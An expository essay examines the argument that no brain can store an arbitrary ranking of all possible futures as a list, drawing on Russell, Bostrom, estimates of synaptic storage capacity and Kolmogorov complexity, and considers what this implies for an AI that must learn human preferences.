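# Why No One Can Store a Ranking of All Possible Futures: The Counting Argument and What an AI Would Have to Learn

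## The argument and the definition of preference it addresses

Some researchers in artificial intelligence define what a person wants as a ranking of complete possible futures, from best to worst. According to the counting argument, there are so many ways to order these futures that no brain could store an arbitrary ordering as a list. A person who has such a ranking must therefore produce it by a method that takes much less space to store, and an AI meant to serve that person would have to learn that method.

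Each day, it either rains in a certain town or it doesn't. Each added day doubles the number of possible sequences of rainy and dry days, so 47 days allow 2^47 sequences, or about 140 trillion. Suppose a person named Ana ranks all of these sequences by preference, and her ranking follows no pattern, so knowing where she puts some of them gives no clue to where she puts the rest. On a current estimate of what brains can store, hers could not hold even this ranking (the next section gives the calculation).

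If Ana likes dry days and does not mind which days are dry, the difficulty disappears. Futures with fewer wet days come first, those with equal numbers tie, and this one rule ranks all 140 trillion. The counting argument depends on the difference between these two cases.

### Terms

A *future*, also called a trajectory or a history, is a complete course of events from now on. The 47-day weather records are toy futures that count as complete only because the example ignores everything else. A *feature* is a yes/no fact about a future, such as rain on the ninth day, and n features give 2^n futures. A *ranking* orders all the futures from best to worst, with ties allowed.

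Storage is measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in one yes/no answer, and k bits can distinguish 2^k possibilities. Two days of weather make four futures, which can be ranked in 24 different orders without ties. Four bits can distinguish only 16 possibilities, so recording which order Ana has takes five bits. The *capacity* of a brain, or of any other store, is the largest number of bits it can hold.

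A *stored list* holds a ranking entry by entry, and Ana finds an answer by looking it up. A *generating procedure* is any process that takes descriptions of futures and works out a comparison when somebody asks for one. Counting wet days is a generating procedure, and so is a network of neurons that responds more strongly to one description than to another, even if Ana could never say why.

The *description length* of a thing is the number of bits in its shortest complete specification in some fixed language. A procedure is *compact* if its description length is far below that of the list it replaces. A compact procedure may still be slow, intricate and impossible to put into words. It may even be large, since a procedure that filled half a brain would be compact if the list it replaced needed a thousand brains.

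A ranking written out entry by entry takes up about the same space whatever order it records. Written this way, "fewest wet days first" has 140 trillion entries, as does the patternless order. But "fewest wet days first" can also be written as a short rule, which is impossible for the patternless order.

### Russell's definition

The definition comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine optimizes it. He thinks this is a mistake because people cannot write down their objectives completely and correctly, and a sufficiently capable machine will pursue whatever they did write down. He would rather have machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. By objectives he means, "in more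 technical language, our preferences among lotteries over complete futures".

In decision theory, a *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. If Ana takes a job in another city, there may be a 60% chance that she settles there for good and a 40% chance that she is back within the year. She can choose the job, and with it those odds, but not which outcome follows. The definition uses lotteries because practically every real decision is like this.

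Preferences among lotteries contain more information than a ranking does. If Ana ranks three futures as best, middling and worst, the ranking doesn't show whether she would take the middling one for certain or toss a coin between the other two. Her choice would reflect how much better she considers each future than the next. Russell traces this approach back to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in the seventeenth century that people should maximize expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli later proposed averaging an inner quantity, which he called utility, instead of money. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on rational preference, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). They showed that anyone who meets these conditions can be viewed as maximizing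 expected utility.

The ranking of futures is enough for the counting argument. A lottery can deliver one future with certainty, so a full set of preferences among lotteries includes a ranking of the futures themselves. If that ranking is too large to store as a list, so is the full set of preferences.

Russell (2019) gives an earlier version that is easier to picture. In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a future life the reader might lead, in enough detail and breadth to amount to a virtual experience. Afterwards, he writes, "you could say which you prefer, or express indifference". Indifference corresponds to a tie. Preferences in this sense cover everything a person might care about, "arbitrarily far into the future". No one could sit through such films, and a later section covers what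 a preference between them can then mean.

The films and the later formula do not quite match. A film of Ana's life stops when she dies, but a complete future continues, and she may well care whether her grandchildren's town floods. The wider reading fits better with "everything you might care about". The difference matters little to the counting argument, since a single life already contains far more than 47 yes/no events. Ranking whole courses of events, and not just the states they end in, also allows Ana to care how things came about. Two futures may leave her equally rich at seventy, and she may still prefer the one in which she broke no promises.

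Russell adopts the definition as a working assumption. He calls preference an idealization that fails to match reality in several ways; for example, nobody is born with an adult's preferences. He also ties preference to choice, and thinks a preference that had no effect on any actual or hypothetical choice would probably be meaningless. Because of that link, the counting argument does not refute him. Ana can be disposed to pick one film over the other without already having a record of that comparison in her head. The argument does limit which mechanisms inside her could make the definition true of her.

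### Bostrom's lookup table

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a similar problem for artificial agents in the twelfth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). The chapter deals with what he calls the value-loading problem, which is how to get a value into an agent so that the agent pursues it as a final goal. He argues that nobody can list every situation the agent might meet and prescribe an action for each, or list every possible world and give each a value. A programmer could write a value for every board in tic-tac-toe, because its nine squares, each holding a cross, a nought or nothing, allow at most 3^9 = 19,683 boards. Anything much more complicated has too many states and sequences of states. A motivation system therefore cannot be "a comprehensive lookup table", Bostrom argues, and has to be "a formula or rule" that lets the agent decide what to do in any situation.

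One such formula is a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible world, combined with a rule to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Bostrom adds that there are too many possible outcomes for anyone to calculate expected utility exactly, so a real agent could only approximate it. With a formula, an agent doesn't need to store every answer, but working out the answers can still take a lot of computation.

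Game-playing programs show the same contrast on a smaller scale. According to Russell, the older methods for planning under uncertainty, which came from economics and operations research, typically handle problems with up to a million states. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, has handled backgammon, which has 10^19 positions, and Go, which has 10^170. A Go program of this kind computes an evaluation or a move from the current position instead of storing an entry for every position. Ana's 140 trillion weather records, roughly 10^14, fall between the million states of the older methods and the 10^19 positions of backgammon.

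Giving up the table leaves Bostrom with another difficulty, unrelated to numbers. A programmer who wants the machine to promote happiness has to define happiness, and the definition must ultimately be written in terms of a programming language's basic operations. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) shows how quickly this becomes hard, even for a goal as dull as making paperclips. He asks whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at the first use. He concludes that explicit utility functions are impossible for all but the very simplest goals, and he reads Bostrom's various proposals for giving a machine complex human values as versions of one idea, that the machine must learn its goals.

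The counting argument shows only that the table is too long, not that a rule is impossible to handwrite, which fails for now because nobody knows how to write it. A reader could accept every number in the argument and still believe that the right rule is easy to learn. The computer scientist Ernest Davis comes close to this view in a criticism of Bostrom that appears in *Superintelligence 20*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter. Davis considers an understanding of ethics, as people now understand it, one of the easier problems facing AI. He suggests picking a collection of admirable dead people, whose biographies the machine will have read, and telling it to do nothing that they would mostly have seriously disapproved of. Whether or not it would be safe, this is a compact procedure for generating a ranking, since it needs only one sentence and some biographies. The ranking is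 very coarse, with everything the dead would have tolerated tied at the top.

### The argument in five steps

Russell's definition and the problem of size combine into an argument about people once a brain takes the place of the machine.

1. The possible futures are astronomically many.
2. An arbitrary ranking of them takes more bits than a brain can hold.
3. So no one stores such a ranking as a list.
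4. So any ranking of futures that a person has comes from a compact generating procedure.
5. So an AI that is to serve that ranking must learn the procedure.

Neither Bostrom nor Russell makes this argument in the passages above. Bostrom describes a table that engineers might try to write into a machine, and they, unlike Ana, can always buy more storage. Russell discusses what preferences are and leaves open how a brain holds them.

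Bostrom and Russell each come close to the counting argument once. Bostrom observes that people end up with final goals that contain more information than their genome could. He explains that the genes build a mechanism that acquires goals from experience, much as a newly hatched chick attaches itself to whatever suitable moving object it sees on its first day. This is a capacity argument, but it concerns the genome's capacity. Russell appeals to the limits of human computation to explain why people organize what they do into tasks and subtasks. Someone writing an essay does not consider every possible sequence of words, but decides to write the introduction. The large number here counts possible actions to search through rather than preferences to store. The version of the argument based on the brain's capacity borrows from both men, but it would be a mistake to credit it to either.

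Some steps of the argument are much more secure than others. The claim that there are astronomically many futures is arithmetic, provided their features can vary independently, because each new feature doubles the count. An objector may reply that Ana does not tell most of these futures apart. If so, her ranking is full of ties, but something in her still has to put each future into the right group of tied futures. Doing that for 140 trillion descriptions takes either a procedure or another enormous list.

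The number of bits in an arbitrary ranking can also be calculated, but the capacity of a brain is a rough measurement, so the second step is only as reliable as the comparison between the two. If the comparison holds, the third step follows.

The step from ruling out a stored list to concluding that Ana's ranking comes from a compact procedure can be disputed, because it works only if she has a ranking. The phrase "any ranking of futures that a person has" is conditional for that reason. She might have firm views about a few thousand futures and none about the rest. Or her answers might change with the wording of the question, in which case some process in her head would still produce them, but they would not form a ranking.

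The last of the five steps is the most open to objection, because "serve" and "learn the procedure" can each mean several things. Ana ranks futures by counting wet days and preferring fewer. A machine that counts dry days and prefers more will agree with her about all 140 trillion futures, although it uses a different calculation. Russell calls for this kind of agreement in his book, where he says machines should learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating their predictions as uncertain and incomplete. Even a machine that only predicts can go wrong if it copies too much, because whatever produces a person's choices also produces her mistakes. In his 2022 essay, Russell gives the example of a lost game of chess, where a machine that saw the losing move and assumed the player was perfectly rational might well conclude that she had wanted to lose.

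## Counting the rankings and measuring the brain

Ana's weather records cover 47 days because 47 is the smallest number of yes/no features for which a patternless ranking is too large to store in a human brain, on a generous estimate of what its synapses can hold. That number comes from comparing the bits an arbitrary ranking needs with the bits a brain can store, and estimates of the brain's capacity differ by a factor of several million.

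### The cost of a list

Suppose there are N futures and no ties. Any of the N can come first, any of the remaining N − 1 can come second, and so on down to the last. The number of possible rankings is therefore N × (N − 1) × ... × 1, written N! and called N factorial. A store of k bits has 2^k different states. If N! is larger than 2^k, at least two rankings must share a state, and that state doesn't show which one was stored. To be able to hold any ranking Ana might have, a store therefore needs at least log2(N!) bits, where log2(x) is the number of times you double 1 to reach x.

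A pack of 52 cards can be arranged in 52! orders, roughly 2^226, so recording one order takes 226 bits. People can memorize a list like this. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, report that in 2018 the world record holder studied a shuffled pack for 12.74 seconds and, after a wait of about five minutes, recalled every card in order. Someone with preferences about only 52 futures could likewise memorize them as a ranked list.

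For large N there is a convenient approximation:

log2(N!) ≈ N × (log2 N − 1.44)

Naming one future out of N takes log2 N bits. Each successive entry in the ranking has fewer futures left to choose from, and the last has only one. This saves an average of 1.44 bits per entry (1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). With n features, N is 2^n and log2 N is n, so the ranking takes about 2^n × (n − 1.44) bits. Adding one feature doubles the number of entries and lengthens the average entry by one bit.

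| Features | Futures | An arbitrary ranking | One acceptable-or-not mark per future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 8,800 bits (1.1 kilobytes) | 1,024 bits |
| 20 | 1 million | 2.4 megabytes | 131 kilobytes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 3.8 gigabytes | 134 megabytes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 5.3 terabytes | 137 gigabytes |
| 47 | 140 trillion | 800 terabytes (6.4 × 10^15 bits) | 18 terabytes |

Allowing ties makes little difference. Four futures have 24 orders without ties and 75 with them, but for large N ties add only about half a bit per future, which raises the total at 47 features by just over 1%.

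Some readers may find a full ranking too much to ask of anyone, so the last column assumes that Ana only sorts futures into acceptable and unacceptable. If her sorting follows no pattern, she needs one bit for each future, or 2^n bits. At 47 features, this is about 45 times fewer bits than a full ranking needs, but the number still doubles with every added feature. All these figures are for arbitrary rankings, and a ranking with a pattern may need far fewer bits.

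Tic-tac-toe and chess illustrate how fast the storage needed for a ranking grows. In tic-tac-toe, a ranking of futures has to cover whole games and not just boards, since two games can reach the same board by different routes. There are 255,168 possible games if play stops when somebody wins. An arbitrary ranking of them takes about half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo. In chess, each side has 20 possible first moves, so there are 400 ways to play one move each. After five moves each, there are about 69 trillion sequences, and an arbitrary ranking of them takes nearly 400 terabytes. A typical position offers around thirty legal moves, so there are roughly 10^118 possible games with forty moves per side.

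The 15-puzzle is a pocket toy in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame. According to Russell, it has about ten trillion states, and the 24-tile version has about eight trillion trillion. Storing an arbitrary ranking of the 15-puzzle's states would take about 4 × 10^14 bits, which is close to the lower of the two synapse-based estimates of what a human brain can hold.

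### What a brain can hold

One way to estimate the brain's capacity is to measure how much people remember, rather than study the brain's physical structure. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) does this by several methods. Some of its estimates use the rates at which people take information into very long-term memory and lose it again. Others use the amount of information people need for the things they do from memory. The results were around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

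Counting the brain's synapses gives much larger figures. Synapses are the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and neuroscientists look for memory there because a synapse's strength changes with experience. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* reports estimates of 10^13 to 10^15 synapses in the brain, but warns against treating these counts as memory capacity, since the brain is highly redundant and nobody has shown that every synapse contributes.

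To convert a count of synapses into bits, we need to know how many strengths a synapse can reliably have. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) found a way to measure this in rats in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. Occasionally the same axon (a neuron's output fibre) connects twice to the same dendrite (a branch that receives input). Both synapses have then received the same signals, and the same neuron has responded. If experience sets a synapse's strength precisely, the two should be equally strong, and any difference shows how imprecise the process is.

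The researchers used electron microscope images of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. They reconstructed a block of tissue measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and added pairs from two more animals, which gave them 17 usable pairs. They estimated each synapse's strength from the size of the dendritic spine head, the small knob on which the synapse sits, because this size correlates closely with other measures of strength. In a typical pair, the spread between the two sizes was about 8% of their average. Across the whole block, the largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues then calculated how many sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer has to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. They got 26 sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

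Some of the same researchers returned to the same tissue with a different method. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted the spine heads into non-overlapping bins, with a width set by the mismatch within pairs, and counted 24 sizes. If all 24 were equally common, a synapse would hold 4.59 bits; with the frequencies they found, it holds 4.1. In *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, Samavat et al. (2022) studied another part of the hippocampus after strong stimulation of the kind that strengthens synapses, and found only 10 distinct states, or about 3 bits.

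At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses hold 4.7 × 10^14 bits and 10^15 synapses hold ten times as much. These totals are extrapolated from only 17 pairs of rat synapses. The counting argument also needs an upper bound on what a brain can store, but Bartol and colleagues describe 4.7 bits per synapse as a lower bound, because measurement error may account for part of the mismatch they saw.

A brain may also store information in which neurons it connects, since it grows new synapses as well as changing the strength of existing ones. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats this as a second source of capacity, equal to the logarithm of the number of places where a synapse could grow. Real neurons can reach only a small part of the brain. If every synapse could instead connect to any of the roughly 86 billion neurons, that would add 36 bits per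 synapse to the 4.7 from strength, and 10^15 synapses would hold about 4 × 10^16 bits. Even without that unrealistic assumption, the bound assumes an observer who can inspect each synapse directly. A brain has to retrieve its information through the firing of neurons, and may recover much less.

A newer paper, *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, analyses a standard model of associative memory and finds that synapses interact synergistically, so a group can carry information about the stored data that its members do not carry individually. This makes it hard to say what any one synapse remembers, but it cannot raise the limit on how much they store together. If each synapse has 26 distinguishable strengths, two synapses have at most 26 × 26 joint states. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, estimates the storage needed for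 a complete map of the synapses in the human brain, including their coordinates and sizes. That figure need not match how much the brain can remember.

### How a list could get into the brain

Ana's genome also limits how long a list she could inherit. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so at two bits a letter it can carry about 6 × 10^9 bits. That would be the maximum length of her list even if all her DNA did nothing but record preferences.

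She could learn what she doesn't inherit, but people take in information slowly. Zheng and Meister put the rate at about 10 bits a second. Their simplest case is a good typist, who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about ten bits a second. Other activities range from about 5 bits a second, for champions memorizing binary digits, to 50, for the fastest recognition of objects. These rates count only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key a little harder does not.

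At 10 bits a second, without sleep, Ana would take in about 2.5 × 10^10 bits in 80 years. At that rate, she would need a quarter of an hour to learn an arbitrary ranking over 10 features, 23 days for 20 features, and 97 years for 30.

The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can pass on about 1.6 gigabits a second, but Zheng and Meister doubt that much of this stays in the brain unnoticed. They cite experiments in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which rewired part of the kittens' visual cortex. Allowing for head movements, the kittens saw edges within about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180. Zheng and Meister calculate that a brain that learned this perfectly has gained log2(180/40) bits, or about two. The example concerns the early development of vision, and it doesn't prove that the brain absorbs nothing else unnoticed. But even if Ana kept every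 bit that her senses delivered for 80 years, at a billion bits a second, she would have 2.5 × 10^18 bits, which is too few to store an arbitrary ranking over 56 features.

These limits on learning leave one gap, because a ranking could also arise by chance. If some of Ana's neurons had connected at random before she was born, she might have an arbitrary ranking that came from neither her genes nor her experience. Her brain would still have to store it, so the limit on storage still applies, and the ranking would have no connection with anything that has ever happened to her.

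### Where the list overflows

| Store or supply | Bits | Full ranking overflows at | Acceptable-or-not marks overflow at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned memory (Landauer) | 10^9 | 26 features | 30 features |
| Human genome | 6 × 10^9 | 28 | 33 |
| 80 years at 10 bits a second (Zheng and Meister) | 2.5 × 10^10 | 30 | 35 |
| 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits (Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10^14 | 44 | 49 |
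| 10^15 synapses at 4.7 bits (Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10^15 | 47 | 53 |

The largest brain estimate in the table is 4.7 million times the smallest, but it raises the limit only from 26 features to 47. Each new feature slightly more than doubles the storage the list needs, so a brain with a million times the capacity can handle about 20 more features.

For the same reason, the doubts about synapses matter less than expected. Replacing 4.7 bits per synapse with the 4.1 reported by Samavat and colleagues changes neither of the limits based on synapses. At 3 bits, each limit drops by one feature. The very generous allowance for wiring raises the higher limit from 47 to 50. If only a hundredth of the synapses were involved in preferences, the limits would fall by six or seven. That fraction seems closer to the truth, since much of the brain is used for seeing, moving and remembering faces.

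The cutoff of 47 features is therefore approximate. At 47 features, the list needs 6.4 × 10^15 bits against a capacity of 4.7 × 10^15, and that capacity could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With 60 days of weather instead of 47, an arbitrary ranking would fill more than 14,000 brains of the largest size in the table, so it would not fit even if the capacity were ten times larger.

Landauer offers a reason to think the practical limit is well below 47. He noticed that the brain has more synapses than it seems to need for what people remember, and speculated that the surplus lets people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively. If he is right, those extra synapses are not free to store a list. This is a guess about how memory works, though, and the argument does not depend on it.

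### Notebooks, continuous brains and endless futures

Ana could store the ranking outside her head. For 47 features it would take 800 terabytes, which fit on a few dozen large hard drives. This works for the toy example, but a few more features would exceed any available storage. Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, deliberately overestimated the memory of all the computers in existence in 2001 and got 10^21 bits. An arbitrary ranking over 64 features would need more than that. With a thousand times as much memory, a ranking over 74 features would still not fit.

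Lloyd's main calculation estimates how many bits the observable universe can register. A physical system with 2^n distinguishable quantum states can register n bits, and the number of states depends on the system's energy and volume. Lloyd calculated the maximum by supposing that all matter had turned into radiation, and found about 10^90 bits. A ranking of futures described by 291 features needs more than that, so a year of Ana's rainy and dry days is already too much. If gravity can also store information, he puts the maximum at about 10^120 bits, but he warns that an accurate figure needs a quantum theory of gravity, which does not yet exist. With that maximum, the ranking would become too large at 391 features, or about thirteen months of weather.

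Using a notebook also doesn't shorten the time needed to record the ranking. If the preferences are Ana's, the entries have to come from her, and at 10 bits a second she would need about 20 million years to dictate the 47-day ranking. A machine could fill in the entries for her only if it could work them out.

A more philosophical reply is that the brain is not a digital store. A synapse's strength can vary smoothly, so it has infinitely many possible values. In principle, one could then store a ranking of any length in a single synapse by writing it as the digits of a decimal and setting the synapse's strength to exactly that number.

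But to read the list back, some part of Ana's brain would have to measure the synapse to nearly two quadrillion decimal places. In the rats, synapses with the same history already differed by several percent. Samavat and colleagues make the general point that no information can be stored without precision. Synaptic strengths also change after experience sets them. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* describes how the number of receptors on a spine fluctuates at random, which spreads the strengths out and can erase what they record unless the cell spends energy to keep them in place.

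Continuous synaptic strengths may offer little advantage even in theory. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) compared the calculated capacity of model synapses that have a limited number of fixed strengths with that of synapses that have continuous, unbounded strengths. The two stored similar amounts as long as the number of synapses per neuron stayed below a certain limit, which was comparable to the numbers found in biology. The number of states a brain can tell apart limits its capacity, and noise keeps that number finite.

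Neither reply refutes the third step of the argument, that nobody stores an arbitrary ranking as a list. Some critics of the step about the number of futures think it gives too low a count. If time never ends, or if events can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, there are infinitely many futures and N! is not defined. That would make the list even harder to store. Suppose we pick, for each of the 140 trillion weather records, one complete future that contains it. A ranking of all futures also ranks the ones we picked, so it needs at least as much space as a ranking of the records alone.

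The count of 2^n is too high when constraints between features rule out some combinations, as other critics may point out. If rainy and dry days always alternated, Ana would have only two futures to rank, however many days she looked ahead. If only one combination in a million is possible, 67 features produce about as many futures as 47 independent ones. A complete ranking must still include every possible combination, even an unlikely one such as a drought that Ana will almost certainly never see.

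### How many features a life has

Ana might care about much more than the weather, and counting what she could do gives a far larger number of futures. In *Human Compatible*, Russell estimates how many choices a person's brain makes in controlling the body. It can send commands to some six hundred muscles about ten times a second, or about 6,000 commands a second, twenty million an hour and twenty trillion in a lifetime. If each command were only a choice between contracting a muscle and leaving it alone, there would be 2^(twenty trillion) possible lives. An arbitrary ranking of futures with just 291 features is already too large to store in the observable universe.

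Most of those differences don't matter to anyone. Ana does not care exactly when she blinked on a Tuesday in March, and Zheng and Meister would call the timing noise. Their much lower rate of 10 bits a second gives a more conservative count because it leaves out variations that make no difference to what a person is doing. At that rate, five seconds of purposeful activity can go in about 2^50 ways, which is more than the number of ways Ana's 47 days of weather could go. Half a minute of typing can produce about 2^300 different texts, too many for the observable universe to hold even an acceptable-or-not mark for each.

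Russell worked out his figure of twenty trillion to show how far people are from perfect rationality, which would mean choosing the best of all the lives open to them. For comparison, he imagines a computer at the limits of physics, a design he takes from Lloyd, running a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest machine of his day. If it spent a year listing every possible sequence of English words, it would get as far as sequences of eleven words. He argues that nobody could search through so many lives to find the best one, and he makes no claim about storage.

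## From "not a list" to "a generating procedure"

If Ana can compare any two futures without a list, something in her head must work out the comparison when somebody asks. According to the fourth step of the counting argument, whatever does this is compact. A short proof supports that claim, but the claim is weaker than it sounds, and it does not establish that any part of her brain deals specifically with values.

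### The pigeonhole proof

Suppose Ana and her brother Luis compare the same pairs of futures, hearing the same words in the same order in the same quiet room. Each question carries a great deal of information because it describes two complete futures, but Ana and Luis both receive all of it. If their rankings differ anywhere, their brains must have been in different states.

Under fixed conditions of questioning, each state of a brain yields at most one ranking, so brains with a capacity of C bits can realize at most 2^C rankings. This follows from the pigeonhole principle, since any further rankings would have to share a state. A two-bit brain has four states, so it can realize at most four of the 24 rankings of four two-day weather sequences.

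The proof needs Ana to answer under fixed conditions. If she prefers one film before lunch and the other after it, she has two rankings, and the time of day helps determine which one she reports. Long questioning would change her too, and 47 features give about 10^28 pairs of futures to compare. So the proof concerns how she would answer if each pair were the first she was asked about, with her brain in the same state every time. If chance events in her neurons still changed her answer, she would have no single ranking to explain.

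C also has to cover everything in a brain that can affect an answer, which may include more than synapses. Including the rest would not change the conclusion, because an arbitrary ranking of 60 days of weather would already take thousands of brains to store.

The counting argument limits how many rankings brains can have, but not which ones. The two-bit creature's four rankings could be any four of the 24 possible, including four with nothing obvious in common.

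### Almost all rankings have no short description

To define a pattern, we need the exact form of description length, called Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given thing. A program that prints "dry, wet" five hundred times is hardly longer than one that prints it five times. But the shortest program that prints the results of a thousand coin tosses usually has to contain all thousand results.

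The length depends on the programming language. A program written for one language will run in another if you put an interpreter in front of it, so switching languages adds at most the length of the interpreter, however large the output is.

An arbitrary ranking over 10 features takes 8,769 bits to store. There are 2^4,000 programs of exactly 4,000 bits, half as many of 3,999 bits, and so on down, so there are fewer than 2^4,001 in all. Each program prints at most one ranking, so fewer than one ranking in 2^4,700 has a description of 4,000 bits or less. Fewer than one in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than the full 8,769.

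If Ana has a ranking over 60 features, it is one of the rare compressible ones. We could specify it with a general account of how a brain in a given state answers questions, plus C bits for the state of Ana's brain. The general account may be long, but it doesn't grow with the number of features, whereas the list takes 6.8 × 10^19 bits for 60 features. Calling her ranking "patterned" means only that it has a description far shorter than its list.

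A ranking can follow a pattern and still look random. A cipher with a 256-bit key could scramble "fewest wet days first" into an order that looks like noise, but the rule, the cipher and the key would together still give a short description of it. No general method can find such descriptions, because no program can calculate the shortest description of every possible output. Beyond a certain length, nobody can even prove that a particular sequence has no short description, although almost all sequences have none.

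A ranking can also have a pattern and still contain a long list. At 10 bits a second, Ana could learn a patternless ranking over 29 features in 47 years. If she then treated all futures that agree on those 29 features as tied, she would have a highly compressible ranking over 60 features, but most of what she had learned would be a plain list of 537 million entries. The fourth step rules out a list of all the futures, but still allows very large lists within a ranking.

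### The whole brain or a part of it

The conclusion that Ana's ranking comes from a compact procedure has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the procedure is her whole brain. The proof establishes this, since C counts the state of everything in her head. But the same proof applies to anything else she is disposed to do, such as yawn at some films and not at others, so the weak reading tells us almost nothing about her preferences.

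On the strong reading, a smaller part of her brain carries her values and is separable from the rest, so someone could in principle copy that part without her French vocabulary or her habit of misjudging distances. The counting argument doesn't support this, because C limits the total and stays the same whether her preferences depend on one small region or on every synapse.

A short description of Ana's ranking would not settle the matter either. Even if she ranks the weather by the number of wet days, her brain may not contain a counter. She might dislike damp shoes and worry about her hay, and the two concerns together might produce the same ranking. Her values may also be hard to separate from what she knows. Suppose a dinner guest in one of the films makes a cruel remark. Whether Ana minds depends on whether she notices the cruelty, which may require much of what she knows about people.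 A part of her brain that held her values without that knowledge could not rank the film.

A compact procedure is short to write down, but it can be far too slow to use. In chess, "rank positions by the result of perfect play" is a short rule, since it needs only the rules of the game and an instruction to search to the end. Nobody can carry it out, because there are far too many possible games. Likewise, a short rule might determine which of two futures Ana prefers, even though she would need longer than her lifetime to work out the answer.

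A compact procedure may also be impossible to put into words. An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding with a large set of numbers, called weights, which engineers adjust by training the network on examples. A network with a million 8-bit weights takes up one megabyte, while an arbitrary ranking of Ana's 47-day weather records takes up 800 million times as much space. Yet perhaps nobody can explain what the network does more briefly than by listing all million weights.

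### The same inference elsewhere

The best-known inference from "too many to list" to "a procedure" concerns language. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences. No brain could store a list of them, yet people understand new sentences all the time. The linguist Noam Chomsky goes further, holding that the mechanisms for understanding language can handle sentences of any length. Block points out that this idealization ignores boredom, limited memory and death.

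The number of sentences shows that speakers have some procedure, but researchers need another kind of evidence to learn what it is like. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that Ana loves Luis can also think that Luis loves Ana. They took this as a sign that thoughts have parts that the mind can recombine.

The inference is also safer for language than for preferences. Anyone can test whether speakers understand new sentences by giving them some. It is much harder to test whether Ana has a preference between every two futures, and the fourth step assumes that she does.

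Beliefs raise the same storage problem. Most people believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, and a million similar things, without ever having considered them. The example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The blog post *zebras dont wear overcoats* (2015) cites it as a challenge to the view that every belief has its own representation in the head. In the Big Think interview *Daniel Dennett*, Dennett argues that beliefs belong to wider systems of ideas and that a brain could not store them like a library of sentences.

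Ana might prefer one film to another without ever having thought about either, just as she might believe that zebras don't wear overcoats without ever having considered it. The facts about zebras settle what to believe, so people who reason in different ways will reach the same answer, and it seems natural to say that they believed it all along. But if Ana works out her film preference in two ways and gets two different answers, no outside fact decides between them, so it is less clear that she had a preference before she was asked.

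Block's example is a machine that uses a table. He imagines programmers listing every hour-long typed conversation between two people in which one of them always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with that sentence and types the second sentence from it. After each further remark, it does the same, matching the whole conversation so far. It could keep up its side of any hour-long conversation. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

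If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 meaningful ones, the list has 10^1500 entries. Block's critics might object that this is far too many to store in the observable universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is arguing against defining intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute that definition.

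The counting argument can't use this reply, because the argument depends on what is physically possible. Ana's answers, however good, never prove that she has no table, since a table could supply the same answers. We can rule out a table only because it wouldn't fit in her head.

Block also considers machines without a complete table. One combines a small number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitates a psychiatrist. That program looks for key words and ranks them, so that "father" takes priority over "everybody", and it gives a stock remark when it finds none. A brain could compare futures partly in this way, by reacting to whichever detail stands out most. That procedure would also be compact, although it isn't the kind people usually imagine when they talk about a person's values.

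Another of Block's machines imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in her body. Others would simulate her neurons or her psychology. The particle simulator would not need a larger table for longer conversations, since it would keep solving the same equations. Each of these machines could generate Ana's ranking. Block does not consider the particle simulator intelligent, and no line of its program would correspond to a value. It is an extreme case of the weak reading, and the counting argument gives no reason to prefer the psychological simulation to the particle simulator.

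In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), the legal scholar John Mikhail defends a view much closer to the strong reading. He models the study of moral judgment on Chomsky's linguistics and argues that the mind contains a complex set of rules, concepts and principles, possibly specific to morality. His examples include trolley problems, such as whether you may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

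Mikhail thinks two legal rules that people know tacitly can explain an indefinitely large class of these cases. The first prohibits intentional battery. The second, the principle of double effect, can permit a harm as a side effect of a good act but not as a means to it.

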